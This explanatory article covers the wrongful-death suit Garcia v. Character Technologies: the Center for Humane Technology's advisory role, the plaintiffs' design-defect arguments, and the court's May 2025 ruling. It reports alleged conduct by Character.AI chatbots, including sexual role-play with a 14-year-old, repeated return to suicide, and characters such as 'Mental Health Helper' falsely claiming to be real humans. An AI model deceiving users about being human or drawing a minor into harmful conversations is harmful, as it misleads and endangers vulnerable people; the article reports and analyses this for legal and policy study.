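# The Center for Humane Technology's role in Garcia v. Character Technologies

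## What was the case about, and what did the Center for Humane Technology do in it?

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was a wrongful-death lawsuit over an AI chatbot. Megan Garcia of Orlando, Florida, filed it in October 2024 after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had spent about ten months talking with the characters on an app called Character.AI. She sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, Inc., its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, Google, and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Garcia (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that she was the first person in the United States to file such a suit against an AI company.

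The Center for Humane Technology (CHT), a US non-profit that works on the incentives behind social media and AI, advised Garcia's lawyers on how the technology works and helped present the case to the press and policymakers. It was not a party to the case and did not represent anyone in it.

### The suit and the alleged facts

The federal court for the Middle District of Florida docketed the complaint on 22 October 2024. The lawyers announced it the next day, so some reports, such as Miller and Lennett's *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against Character.AI Over Teen's Suicide* (2024), give 23 October as the filing date.

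*Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship, Negligence, Filial Loss of Consortium* (Bergman, Marquez-Garrett, Draper and colleagues, 2024), filed by Garcia's lawyers, alleges that Sewell began using the app in April 2023, just after he turned 14, and that his mental health then declined quickly. According to the complaint, he withdrew to his bedroom, quit a school basketball team, lost sleep and did worse in class. A therapist saw him five times in late 2023 and diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder, without knowing about the app. The complaint also alleges that chatbots engaged him in sexual role-play although he had made clear he was a minor, and that one of them kept returning to the subject of suicide after he raised it. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone because of trouble at school. He found it on 28 February, messaged a chatbot playing a *Game of Thrones*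 character, and died that evening.

No jury weighed these allegations. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida assumed they were true in its *Order* (2025), as a judge must when defendants ask for early dismissal, and the companies had agreed to settle by January 2026, according to Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. Meetali Jain, one of Garcia's lead lawyers, said in the Center for Humane Technology's podcast episode *What Can We Do About Abusive AI Companions Like Character.AI?* (2024) that there may have been factors in the boy's life other than the chatbot, and that she did not think anyone on the team disputed this. She contended that over several months one character drew him into a fantasy world that he came to prefer to his own.

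### Character.AI and Google

Character.AI lets users chat with many "characters", including fictional people, imitations of celebrities, and supposed therapists and tutors. Users can also make their own by entering a name, a greeting and a description. The replies are generated by a large language model (LLM), a system trained on huge amounts of text to produce likely continuations. The app was free, with a premium tier at $9.99 a month, and Bergman and colleagues put its downloads at more than 10 million. Until the summer of 2024, the app stores listed it as suitable for children aged 12 and up.

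Both founders came from Google, where they worked on LaMDA, an LLM for open-ended conversation. According to allegations summarised by the district court, they wanted to release LaMDA to the public in 2021, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left that November to start their own company and launched Character.AI on the web about a year later. In May 2023 Google began supplying the start-up with cloud computing and received a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. On 2 August 2024, less than three months before Garcia sued, Character.AI announced a deal worth $2.7 billion in which Google took a non-exclusive licence to the start-up's LLM and hired back Shazeer, De Freitas and several key employees. Nolan (2025) reported in *A mother suing Google and a chatbot site over her son's suicide* that by the following spring Shazeer was co-leading Gemini,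 Google's flagship model.

Google was a defendant because of this history. Jain said that Google either tacitly sent the founders off to build what it would not release under its own name, or at least knew the dangers and supplied the computing power anyway. Google rejected both claims. Its representatives told the press that the company had no part in developing Character.AI's products. In court, Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app, and that investing in a company and selling it services is not aiding and abetting.

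### The lawyers and their consultant

Two organisations brought the case, and lawyers from both signed the complaint. The Social Media Victims Law Center (SMVLC), a law firm Matthew Bergman founded in 2021, brings product-liability suits against technology companies. Jain leads the Tech Justice Law Project (TJLP), a legal non-profit that later shortened its name to Tech Justice Law.

By her own account, Jain was the first of them to hear from Garcia. Public debate about AI harm had been mostly hypothetical, and her organisation, TJLP, had been waiting for a concrete case, probably one involving a child. Jain recalled that Garcia emailed her on a Friday afternoon, about two months after Sewell's death, and that when she phoned back she knew "within minutes" that this was that case. Jain did not say when or how CHT joined, but it was on the team by the time the suit became public. The lawyers'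 announcement, Tech Justice Law Project's *New Federal Lawsuit Reveals Character.AI Chatbot's Predatory, Deceptive Practices*, names SMVLC and TJLP as Garcia's representatives and says they had "expert consultation" from CHT.

An expert consultant has a less formal role in a lawsuit than the parties, the lawyers or an expert who testifies. The parties bring or answer the claims and are bound by the result. The lawyers sign the filings and owe duties to their client. Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, an expert hired to testify normally has to provide a written report, and the other side can question them under oath. A consultant who does not testify teaches the legal team, checks its facts and suggests lines of inquiry, and under the same rules the other side can obtain that work only in exceptional circumstances.

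Outside groups can also address the judge directly as friends of the court, or *amici curiae*. Two digital-rights organisations, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, did so in a proposed *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025) supporting an immediate appeal. Such briefs are public, so anyone can read and criticise them. CHT advised the lawyers in private, so nearly everything known about its advice comes from CHT or those lawyers.

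### What CHT says it did

The lawyers' announcement confirms little more than that the Center for Humane Technology (CHT) consulted on the case. The details come from CHT's *Litigation Case Study* on the Character.AI suit and an earlier version of the same page, *Policy in Action*, which credits the work to CHT's policy team. CHT divides its role into technical, communications and policy work.

CHT says it briefed and trained the lawyers on how Character.AI works and on the role of its design in the alleged harm. It also says it researched Character.AI's design and the psychological risks of similar chatbots, and that this research "demonstrated" that Sewell's experience was not a one-off. The case study includes no method, sample or results to support so strong a claim.

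The best first-hand evidence of the briefing is the podcast of 7 November 2024, on which Jain appeared with Camille Carlton, CHT's policy director. Carlton explained that every character, including those that users make, runs on the company's one underlying model, so users control only some high-level instructions. She also said that both founders had co-authored a Google research paper that discusses people's tendency to treat chatbots as human. Both points are in the complaint. That fits CHT's account of having taught the lawyers, but it cannot show who learned what from whom, and the complaint also drew on other sources. Bergman and colleagues acknowledge in their footnotes that the complaint's distinction between low-risk and high-risk anthropomorphic design (design choices that make software seem human) comes from a report by Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a consumer-advocacy group.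 Carlton used the same distinction on the podcast.

CHT also had no access to the company's internal information at this stage, so the team worked from the public product, published research and inference. When the podcast's host, CHT co-founder Tristan Harris, asked what data had trained the model, Jain answered, "We don't know," and Carlton offered what she called fair assumptions based on how most such models are trained. Carlton's background is in policy. Seton Hall Law's speaker biography, *Camille Carlton*, lists work on platform power and governance at UC Berkeley and a master's degree in economic development. CHT does not name the other people who worked on the case, so it is hard to tell how much engineering knowledge informed the technical advice.

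CHT's communications work is better documented. CHT says it helped shape the argument that a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks, had pushed Character.AI into releasing an unsafe product. Two days after the court docketed the suit, CHT released a podcast episode, *When the "Person" Abusing Your Child is a Chatbot* (2024), which included a full interview with Garcia by the journalist Laurie Segall. When the judge let most of the case go ahead in May 2025, Jain and Carlton responded in CHT's *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability*. As a small piece of outside evidence, El-Yaouti's *Popular App Character.AI Responsible for Florida Teen's Death, Says Wrongful Death Lawsuit* (2024) credits CHT for the photograph of Garcia and her son.

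By CHT's count, media outlets including the *New York Times*, *People* and *Der Spiegel* had covered the case more than 150 times by June 2025. The count does not show how much of that coverage CHT brought about and how much a first lawsuit of this kind would have drawn anyway. CHT was also not handling the press alone. The lawyers' announcement lists a contact for reporters at Bryson Gillette, a public-relations firm.

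For its policy work, CHT lists invitations to "share insights at convenings" with the European Commission, at a conference for state attorneys general, and at SXSW, the festival in Austin, Texas. This wording is vaguer than a claim to have formally briefed officials, and CHT gives no dates, speakers or texts. The lawyers' comments make it fairly clear that the team wanted such an audience. Jain described the litigation as proceeding alongside public dialogue, talks with legislators and approaches to regulators, and said that Garcia herself saw the suit as one piece of a larger puzzle. Publicity and lobbying were part of the plan from the start, and CHT, a non-profit with a podcast and a policy team, could do both.

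### Testimony, payment and the tests

It is unclear whether CHT ever submitted anything to the court under its own name. Neither its case study nor the lawyers' announcement mentions a declaration or an expert report. The body of the original complaint does not name CHT, and neither does the lawyers' later summary of the case, Tech Justice Law's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*. There was little need for expert evidence in the early stages, because a judge who assumes the allegations are true does not need a witness to support them.

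CHT does not say whether anyone paid it. The complaint includes a request for "expert/consultant fees", but such requests are common, and this one does not show that CHT charged a fee.

It is unclear whether CHT staff ran any of the tests described in the complaint. Bergman and colleagues describe trials of the app in June and August 2024, some from accounts that gave a child's age, and attribute them to the "Plaintiff" and two unnamed test users. On the podcast, however, Jain spoke of "testing that we did" and Carlton of "our testing". CHT staff probably took part in some of the testing, or at least worked closely with the results, but neither woman said who ran the tests, and "we" could refer to the wider legal team.

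Both versions of CHT's case study date the suit to November 2024, but it was originally filed in October. CHT may have been thinking of the amended complaint, which seems to date from about November, since the court's order cites November 2024 figures from it.

### Later suits

CHT later advised in at least two more cases. On 9 December 2024, SMVLC and TJLP sued Character.AI, its founders and Google again, in the Eastern District of Texas, on behalf of two families who alleged that the chatbots had manipulated and abused their children. CHT's press release, *New Federal Lawsuit Reveals How Character.AI's Inherently Dangerous Product Designs Harm Children* (2024), repeats the wording used to announce Garcia's suit, listing the same two organisations as counsel and CHT as providing "expert consultation". It also quotes Carlton, which the earlier announcement did not.

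The other case concerned ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot rather than a companion app. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a California state court over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had been using ChatGPT. TJLP was again among the lawyers, this time with the firm Edelson PC instead of SMVLC. The lawyers' release, Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), credits CHT with "technical expertise". Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* on OpenAI describes a narrower role for CHT than it had in Garcia, as expert consultant "on the launch of the case", advising the lawyers on the technology and supplying much of the public messaging about ChatGPT's design.

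## How did the suit argue that the chatbot's design was defective?

Garcia's lawyers argued that Sewell died because of the way Character Technologies had built and sold its app. Suing over the messages alone would have been harder because, as the law professor Ryan Calo told Miller and Lennett, courts are reluctant to blame self-harm on films, video games or anything else that resembles speech. So the lawyers treated the messages as the result of a faulty design. Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* quotes a March 2025 brief in which Garcia argued that the issue went beyond what the chatbot had written to her son, because the defendants had designed a chatbot they knew, or should have known, would write such things.

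The original complaint in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2024) bases this argument on two legal theories, design defect and failure to warn. A design defect is a flaw in how a maker planned a product, and plaintiffs often prove one by pointing to a feasible safer design. Failure to warn means the maker did not tell users, or their parents, about dangers it knew or should have known about. The lawyers pleaded each theory twice, once as strict product liability, which requires no proof that the maker was careless, and once as negligence, which does.

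### Is an app a product?

Strict product liability applies only to products, and the standard examples are physical, such as cars and water heaters. The lawyers therefore stressed how much the app resembles a manufactured good. The company distributes identical copies through the app stores and markets them to millions of people. Once installed, the app has a fixed look and place on the phone, and people operate it with physical swipes. The lawyers also quoted Shazeer, who told a podcast in August 2023 that Character.AI was "a product first company".

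Shazeer's remark is weak evidence, since technology firms call almost anything they release a product. The comparison with manufactured goods is stronger, although users who start with identical copies get different text once they begin typing. Character Technologies answered that product liability law does not cover a service like Character.AI or intangible content and ideas, as Calvert explained in *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct?* (2025). Calo expected the plaintiffs to have difficulty on this point, though he thought courts should reconsider it for software that influences people so strongly. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida later accepted the product argument in part.

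### Who controls what a character says?

Users had created many of the app's characters, so the lawyers had to show that the company was still responsible for what those characters wrote. A character's creator can supply a name, a greeting, a tagline, a description and a longer "definition", which usually contains sample dialogue. Character.AI calls these creators "developers". The lawyers called that label a fiction because creators cannot read other people's conversations with their characters, and so cannot check whether the characters behave as intended. The app also puts the creator's username beside the greeting, on the grounds that the system did not generate that text. The lawyers inferred that the company's model had generated everything after the greeting.

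Who wrote the chatbot's messages matters under Section 230, the US law that shields online services from liability for content that others supply. If the users who set up a character were the authors of its messages, Character Technologies could compare itself to a social network hosting other people's posts. If the company's own model wrote them, the company is an "information content provider" under the statute, and the shield does not cover its own content. The complaint applies that label to Character.AI. On the Center for Humane Technology podcast, Carlton said she saw the talk of user "developers" as an attempt to avoid responsibility in advance. Calo also doubted that the company could use Section 230 as a defence, and it is not among the main arguments that Calvert describes in the company's motion to dismiss.

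The lawyers backed up the control argument with tests. In June 2024 a tester opened an account as a 13-year-old and created three characters:

- "Maggie Lawson", a protector of the Montana countryside, had instructions never to tell anyone a story. When the tester asked for a story about Montana, the chatbot produced one immediately.
- "Clean Talker" had instructions never to curse. When the tester asked for a list of curse words, the chatbot supplied one. In a fresh chat it resisted the same request at first, then gave a few.
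- "Beth Dutton", named after a television character, had instructions never to be romantic or sexual. The chatbot broke them after a few exchanges.

A second tester opened an account on 15 August 2024, giving a date of birth exactly 13 years earlier, and tried characters that the app recommended. The lawyers estimated that the plaintiff's testing took about two hours in total.

The tests show that the model does not reliably follow a creator's instructions. But the story and the curse words are weaker evidence of company control than they seem, because the tester asked for content that the same tester had forbidden when setting up the character. The company's training led the model to follow the later instruction, but a user had still requested the content. "Beth Dutton" would be better evidence if the tester did nothing to invite the romance.

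The sample is also tiny. "Clean Talker" behaved differently in its two chats, so one trial of a character cannot show how often it would fail. The testers were working for the plaintiff and had reason to look for failures. They did not test any rival chatbots, so the results cannot show that Character.AI was worse than its competitors. All the tests took place after Sewell's death. The lawyers themselves believed the company had changed its settings in about July 2024, so the August tester may have used a noticeably different app from the one Sewell used.

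### Human-like features and dependence

The lawyers then argued that the company had made its chatbots seem human to keep people using them. The complaint points to a chat window that looks like an ordinary messaging app, dots that suggest someone is typing, and filler such as "Uhm" and "Heh". In November 2023 the company began adding voices, first for subscribers. The lawyers also alleged that many characters, when asked, insisted they were real people.

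The complaint explained the danger through the ELIZA effect, people's tendency to attribute a mind to a machine that converses. The effect is named after a simple chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum built at MIT in the 1960s. Weizenbaum found that even brief use could produce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Much of this part of the complaint follows *Chatbots Are Not People*, Rick Claypool's 2023 report for Public Citizen. Claypool also describes an experiment, published in 2000, in which people evaluated a computer more favourably when they typed the evaluation on that same computer. Afterwards they firmly denied believing that computers have feelings. People may therefore respond socially to software even when they know it is software, which is a problem for a company that relies on disclaimers.

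Claypool distinguishes between low-risk and high-risk anthropomorphic design. Low-risk design, such as the voice that reads out directions on a GPS device, makes a technology more useful while deceiving people as little as possible. High-risk design adds little or no usefulness but can mislead people into believing the system has human qualities, and a business can then exploit that belief. The lawyers put Character.AI in the high-risk group.

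The distinction works well for a search engine or a bank's help desk but is harder to apply to a role-play app, where much of the appeal is that the chatbot seems like a person. A pirate character, for example, is less convincing if it never says "I". Claypool concedes that the line between helpful and abusive design is fine. The lawyers' best reply is probably that the users included children, for whom the same realism carries more risk.

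The complaint's evidence about children was weaker than its confident wording suggests. The complaint correctly notes that the brain regions involved in impulse control and weighing risks mature late. It then alleges that Character.AI knew minors had "enhanced dopamine responses" to the app, but it cites no study of chatbots for this, and the expert statement it quotes in the same paragraph is about social media.

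The lawyers also wrote that the company "programs" characters to stutter and to claim to be human. An LLM can learn to do both from the human writing in its training data, without anyone programming it to. A model playing a therapist, for example, may claim to be a person because a therapist would. Claypool similarly says that emotions and opinions are unsurprising in text from such systems. He adds that companies already pay workers to reduce toxic output and could reduce misleading human traits as well. The defect argument still holds on that basis, because a company can be at fault for leaving a learned habit in place. The company did have to build the typing dots and voice options, however.

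More recent experiments partly support the link between design and dependence. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), a study of 2,400 people in several countries, varied a chatbot's design characteristics and its conversational sociability separately. Changing the design characteristics alone raised people's ratings of how human-like the chatbot was by 0.20 points, changing its sociability alone raised them by 0.18, and changing both raised them by 0.39. The changes had no significant effect on whether people thought the chatbot was intelligent, competent or conscious, and their effects on engagement and trust were mixed.

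The evidence on dependence is less clear. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot use for four weeks. People assigned to discuss personal matters ended up slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but they also tended to be less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The second result doesn't fit a simple theory that intimacy leads to dependence. People who trusted the chatbot more tended to become more dependent, but this was an exploratory finding about differences between users, so it doesn't show that trust was the cause.

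In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), people who kept using a chatbot for emotional and social purposes came to see it as more human-like. This suggests that while a chatbot that seems human may encourage heavy use, heavy use may also make it seem more human. On average, participants disagreed that they had symptoms of dependence, though 14.8% reported at least one of five symptoms by the end. None of these studies tests the suit's claim, which concerns a 14-year-old who used a role-play app for ten months.

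### Safer designs

To prove a design defect, the lawyers needed to identify alternatives that the company could feasibly have adopted. The complaint gives two overlapping lists of them. The items about human-like features come largely from Claypool, who had catalogued such features and noted that a company can remove any of them. The table compares the main proposals with the alleged facts of Sewell's case.

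| Alternative design | What it might have prevented | Difficulty in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Adults only | Sewell's use of the app altogether | A child can enter a false birth date unless the company checks ages |
| Compulsory subscription, as an age check | Use by children who cannot pay | Sewell paid the $9.99 fee himself with a cash card |
| Parental controls | His parents' ignorance of what he was doing on the app | He allegedly opened a new account on his mother's computer without her knowing |
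| Easy ways to report harm | Repeated harm from the same characters | A user who is attached to a character may not want to report it |
| Explicit material for adults only | The alleged sexual role-play | Needs reliable age checks and filters |
| No realistic voices | Some of the app's realism | Live voice calls arrived only after his death |
| No claims to be human and no invented life stories | Confusion about whether a person was replying | People can become attached to something they know is software |
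| No "I", "um", typing dots or messaging-style layout | Some of the sense of a person at the other end | Removing "I" would make most role-play impossible |

The restrictions on age and sexual content address the alleged harm most directly. The typing dots look minor by comparison, and it would be hard to prove that a plainer chat window would have saved Sewell's life.

Neither list includes a crisis response, such as a pop-up with a helpline number when a user mentions suicide. The omission is strange because Jain objected on the podcast that no such pop-up appears in any of the conversations the team could see. A request for filters against self-harm content appears only much later in the complaint, among the remedies for unjust enrichment.

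Character Technologies had some safeguards. During the August 2024 test, the app notified the user eight times that a reply had broken its guidelines. The lawyers took this as proof that the company could detect and block harmful replies, and argued that it should have blocked the rest. In one conversation, the tester, posing as a child, wrote 80 words and the chatbot wrote 4,135, so it is hard to blame the tester for most of the content. But the notices also show that a filter was catching some of it. The complaint offers no engineering evidence on whether a better filter was feasible in 2023, when Sewell started using the app.

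According to Calvert, the company argued in response that the First Amendment protects the chatbots' output and the public's right to receive it. Calvert notes that the court order Garcia wanted would have made the characters less engaging and apparently much less real. From the company's side, then, a change that Garcia's lawyers called a safety feature would have removed something users valued.

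### The missing warnings

In the failure-to-warn claim, the lawyers alleged that the defendants knew about toxic material in training data, the ELIZA effect and the particular susceptibility of minors, yet let the app stores list the app as suitable for 12-year-olds. The lawyers argued that the later change to a rating of 17 and over showed that a stronger warning had been feasible. Garcia said she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known the dangers.

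The company displayed a disclaimer in each chat: "Remember: Everything Characters say is made up!" The lawyers objected that it was in small type and that the characters contradicted it. When the second tester asked a recommended character called "Mental Health Helper" whether it was a real doctor, it replied that it was a real person, not a bot. Jain said the therapist characters were so insistent that the team sometimes wondered whether a human had taken over.

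The disclaimer would have been a poor warning even in large type, because it tells users that the conversation is fiction but doesn't tell parents that a child might become dependent on the app. The claim is weaker on causation, since Sewell's parents did restrict his phone, and the complaint describes him finding other devices to keep using the app. A warning in 2023 might still have worked better, because it would have reached his parents before the habit formed.

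### The incentive argument

The lawyers also tried to explain why a company would choose a riskier design, and CHT promoted this part of the case most. According to the complaint, Character.AI cost $30 million a month to run and had about 139,000 subscribers paying $9.99 a month. That comes to roughly $1.4 million in monthly revenue, less than 5% of costs. Investors still valued the company at $1 billion in 2023, the year before its deal with Google.

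The lawyers inferred that the company mainly wanted users' conversations and the model it could train on them. This inference has some direct support. The complaint describes a "closed-loop strategy" in which the company trained its own model, ran the chatbots on it, and fed the resulting conversations back into training. *Racing to the Wrong Finish Line*, a statement the Center for Humane Technology (CHT) made to European officials in early 2025, quotes the venture capital firm a16z praising this arrangement when it invested in the company. CHT argued that the wider AI race rewarded companies that released products fastest and kept people talking longest. The lawyers linked this to artificial general intelligence, which the company's website had, until about July 2024, promised to bring to everyone. They also quoted Shazeer saying that the most important thing was to get the technology to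 customers "right now" and let them work out what it was good for.

The complaint contains an error about how much text such training needs. Citing *Machine Learning Trends*, a set of statistics from the research group Epoch AI, it equates 18 trillion tokens with 22.5 trillion words. A token, the unit of text that an LLM processes, is usually shorter than a word, so the number of words should be smaller. The lawyers seem to have divided by 0.8 instead of multiplying, which would have given 14.4 trillion. The error does not affect the argument, but it is surprising in a suit with an expert consultant on technology. It is unclear whether CHT checked that passage.

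A bigger problem is that the financial gap has other explanations. Start-ups often lose money for years while they look for customers, and large companies pay heavily for talented staff. The complaint itself alleges that the founders wanted to raise their own value to big technology firms, and the deal brought them back to Google. A Google spokesperson told the *New York Times* that Google had access to Character.AI's models but not its data. That fits a purchase of people and technology at least as well as a purchase of children's conversations, although a model trained on those conversations could retain some of their value. The lawyers admitted that they could not be certain what the data was worth.

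The plaintiffs did not have to prove the company's motive to establish strict liability, because a design can be defective whatever its maker intended. Motive mattered more to their request for punitive damages, which required them to show that the company had acted recklessly or worse. The claim about motive also gave CHT an argument that applied to the whole industry. After the later Texas suit, Carlton said in a Tech Justice Law Project release that AI developers were racing to "grow user bases and harvest data to improve their models".

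## What did the court decide, and how did the case end?

In an order signed on 20 May 2025 and filed the next day, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed almost all of Garcia's claims to proceed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any judge or jury had examined the evidence, so the order is the main legal result of the case.

### The ruling on each claim

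Conway called the amended complaint "not a model of clarity" but found it clear enough for the defendants to answer. Garcia had decided to drop Alphabet, so Conway dismissed the claims against it without prejudice, which left Garcia free to sue the company again. The table covers the claims other than strict product liability.

| Claim | The defendants' objection | Conway's ruling |
|---|---|---|
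| Negligence | They had no special relationship with Sewell and so owed him no duty | Proceeds: by releasing the app, they created a foreseeable risk that they could control |
| Negligence per se (breaking a safety statute) | The chats were not the simulated sexual activity that a Florida law bans in front of under-16s | Proceeds: neither side had argued the point in any detail |
| Failure to warn | Garcia did not allege that she monitored Sewell's devices or read software warnings | Proceeds: she alleged that she would have kept him off the app if she had known the dangers |
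| Deceptive and unfair trade practices | Garcia did not allege that any deception had harmed Sewell | Proceeds: she alleged that he believed the characters were real |
| Unjust enrichment | Sewell received premium features for his money | Proceeds: access to the app may not have been a fair return for his personal data |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | The conduct was not outrageous, and nobody aimed it at Garcia | Fails: there was no offensive physical contact, and Garcia was not present |

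The negligence ruling matters because a company can owe a duty of care whether it sells a product or a service. Garcia's lawyers had argued in part that the company's control over the app gave it a duty to prevent self-harm, like a hospital's duty to a patient in its custody. Conway found no authority for this and relied instead on a general Florida rule about people who create foreseeable risks.

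In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, criticised nearly every part of the order. He asked how a warning would have reached Garcia, since it was her son who used the app. Her lawyers' answer was that parents can see an app store's age rating. His objection to the unjust enrichment ruling is harder to answer, because courts do not normally ask whether the two sides of a bargain were of equal value, and almost every online business keeps its customers' data.

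### The claims against Google

Conway let two theories against Google proceed. Under the first, the maker of a component is liable if the component is defective and causes the harm, or if the maker takes a substantial part in integrating it into a finished product and that integration makes the product defective and causes the harm. Conway said Google would not count as a supplier if Character.AI had merely used technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that the app's underlying model originated at Google and that the app could not have existed without Google's computing hardware. Conway found these allegations sufficient if true.

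The second theory was aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help in committing it. To show knowledge, Garcia pointed to Google employees' research into the dangers of the company's own models. On help, Google could cite *Twitter v. Taamneh*, a 2023 case in which the Supreme Court held that Twitter had not aided the Islamic State group by offering it the same service as everyone else. Conway found that case different because Google had allegedly tailored its cloud services to Character.AI's needs.

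The knowledge finding was open to challenge because, as Goldman pointed out, Google or Character.AI might have fixed the problems after 2021, and Conway could not yet consider evidence of that. Goldman also feared that any company that licenses out a model could become liable for whatever others build with it. Conway's test does not go quite that far, since either the model itself must be defective or its supplier must have taken a substantial part in the integration. But the supplier of a defective model could be liable even if it had no part in building the app.

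The unjust enrichment claim against Google survived because Garcia alleged that Google had received users' conversations themselves. Conway said that Google's access to models trained on those conversations was not enough to support the claim, because that benefit was only indirect. Google had told the press that it had not received the data, and if that was true, the claim would have failed.

### Product or service?

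Florida's highest court had never decided whether an app is a product. Conway began with cases in which courts had refused to treat ideas as products, including one about the game *Dungeons & Dragons*, and then turned to more recent cases about apps. In *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), a Florida trial court allowed a product claim by someone hit by a Lyft driver, because the alleged defect was that the app distracted drivers. The reasoning was similar in a recommended ruling against the dating app Grindr. Neither is strong authority, since *Brookes* came from a state trial court and the Grindr case settled before the district judge adopted the recommendation.

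Conway ruled that Character.AI is a product where Garcia's claims arise from defects in the app, but not where they arise from "ideas or expressions within the app". She treated the lack of age checks and reporting tools, the characters' human mannerisms, and users' inability to exclude indecent content as matters of design. She treated the sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide as content, but reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

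Goldman called this distinction "completely nonsensical". He argued that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does, that its design is part of the developer's expression, and that product liability should never apply to anything intangible. He added that an app cannot be defective for lacking age checks, because the First Amendment bars the government from requiring them. That last argument weakened in June 2025, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to verify users' ages in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*.

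His main objection is stronger against some of the alleged defects than others. Without reading any messages, a court can decide whether an app should check ages or offer a way to report abuse. The human mannerisms are harder to judge because a character's "Uhm" is both a design feature and part of the text, and Conway did not explain how a jury should separate the two.

Garcia's lawyers read the ruling more broadly. In Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), they said that Character.AI's LLM is itself a product, whereas Conway's conclusion referred to defects in the app. An LLM's output is text, so treating the model as the product would make it even harder to separate design from content.

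### Is a chatbot's output speech?

The defendants' broadest argument was that the First Amendment barred every claim because users had a right to receive the characters' messages. Conway accepted the first step of this argument, ruling that Character Technologies could assert its users' First Amendment rights. Businesses can sometimes assert their customers' rights in court, as a beer vendor did in a 1976 Supreme Court case over an Oklahoma law that set different age limits for men and women buying beer.

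The company still had to show that the chatbot's output was speech, and Conway was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that it was. The defendants had compared the characters to those in video games. The Supreme Court protects video games because they communicate ideas through devices such as plot and dialogue, but Conway said the defendants had not explained how a chatbot does the same.

Conway also relied on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurring opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media moderation. Barrett wrote that an algorithm built to remove posts with a particular message carries out its owner's expressive choice. She was less sure about a platform that uses an LLM to determine which posts are "hateful" and remove them, because a human may not have made the choice. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the LLM example.

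Goldman replied that stringing words together is "literally the definition" of speech, and that the real question is who is speaking. He noted that the defendants had avoided that question by relying on listeners' rights, perhaps so they could deny being publishers in other cases, such as defamation suits.

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech non-profit, argued in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that developers make expressive decisions when they train a model and users guide the replies, so the output is the expression of both. FIRE also used Garcia's own complaint against her. The complaint describes a test in which a character told a story about Montana, and it is hard to say that a story communicates nothing.

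The Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation described how companies and users shape a chatbot's replies. Companies choose the training text, pay people to rate draft replies against written guidelines, and decide which subjects the chatbot should avoid. Users also influence the replies, sometimes without realising it. For example, someone who confides in a chatbot set up to be comforting is in effect asking it for comfort. The two groups took no position on who should win the case.

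A law clinic at the University of Colorado made the best-developed case for the other side in a brief it filed for three youth organisations in March 2025, before Conway ruled. According to Grigic, in *TLPC Files Amicus Brief in First U.S. Case*, the clinic argued that an LLM generates text by statistical methods, without human intent or expressive purpose, and that copyright law already denies protection to work that no human created. It also urged Conway not to dismiss the case before the parties had gathered facts. After the ruling, the Tech Justice Law Project likewise said that the outputs lacked the human intention that expression requires.

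This argument is in tension with the rest of Garcia's case. Her lawyers blamed the company for design choices that shaped what the characters wrote, and FIRE could reply that those choices are themselves the human expression. The two positions are compatible because a company may foresee a harmful reply without intending to say it. But a court would need to know how closely training and instructions determine what a chatbot writes, so the clinic's strongest point is its request for a factual record.

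The answer could decide many similar suits. The American Enterprise Institute commentary *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* argues that First Amendment protection would defeat most injury claims unless plaintiffs could meet the Supreme Court's demanding test for incitement to violence.

### How CHT described the order

On the day of the ruling, Camille Carlton of the Center for Humane Technology (CHT) called it "a tidal shift for AI developers racing their models to market". One early ruling was weak support for that prediction about the industry. CHT was careful in its more specific statements about product law and speech. It said that AI systems "can" be products under the law and that the judge had "questioned" First Amendment protection for chatbots.

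Judge Conway kept the founders, Shazeer and De Freitas, in the case but did not pierce the corporate veil. Piercing the veil means disregarding the legal separation between a company and its owners, so that the owners answer for what the company did. In its case study, the Center for Humane Technology wrongly says the judge "pierced the corporate veil" by keeping the founders in the case.

The dispute was about personal jurisdiction, a court's power over a particular defendant. Garcia conceded that neither Florida's jurisdiction statute nor the constitutional guarantee of due process gave the court direct power over the two men. She argued instead that they were the company's "alter egos". That theory requires three things:

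- The owners dominated the company so completely that it had no independent existence.
- They used the corporate form fraudulently or for an improper purpose.
- That misuse injured the plaintiff.

The amended complaint never used the phrase "alter ego", and the founders said they had not realised Garcia was relying on that theory. Conway found allegations that "conceivably could support" it, including a claim that the founders set up the company to get around Google's safety rules and later left it a shell. She left open whether the court had jurisdiction over the founders, giving Garcia time to gather evidence on the question and letting them renew their objection after 90 days.

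The Tech Justice Law Project, which represented Garcia, made a similar mistake. It said that the founders "were subject to the Court's jurisdiction" because of their personal involvement, that the First Amendment "does not apply here", and that the outputs "are not protected speech". Conway had declined to decide the First Amendment question at that stage, so the defendants could have raised it again with evidence.

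### The attempt at an early appeal

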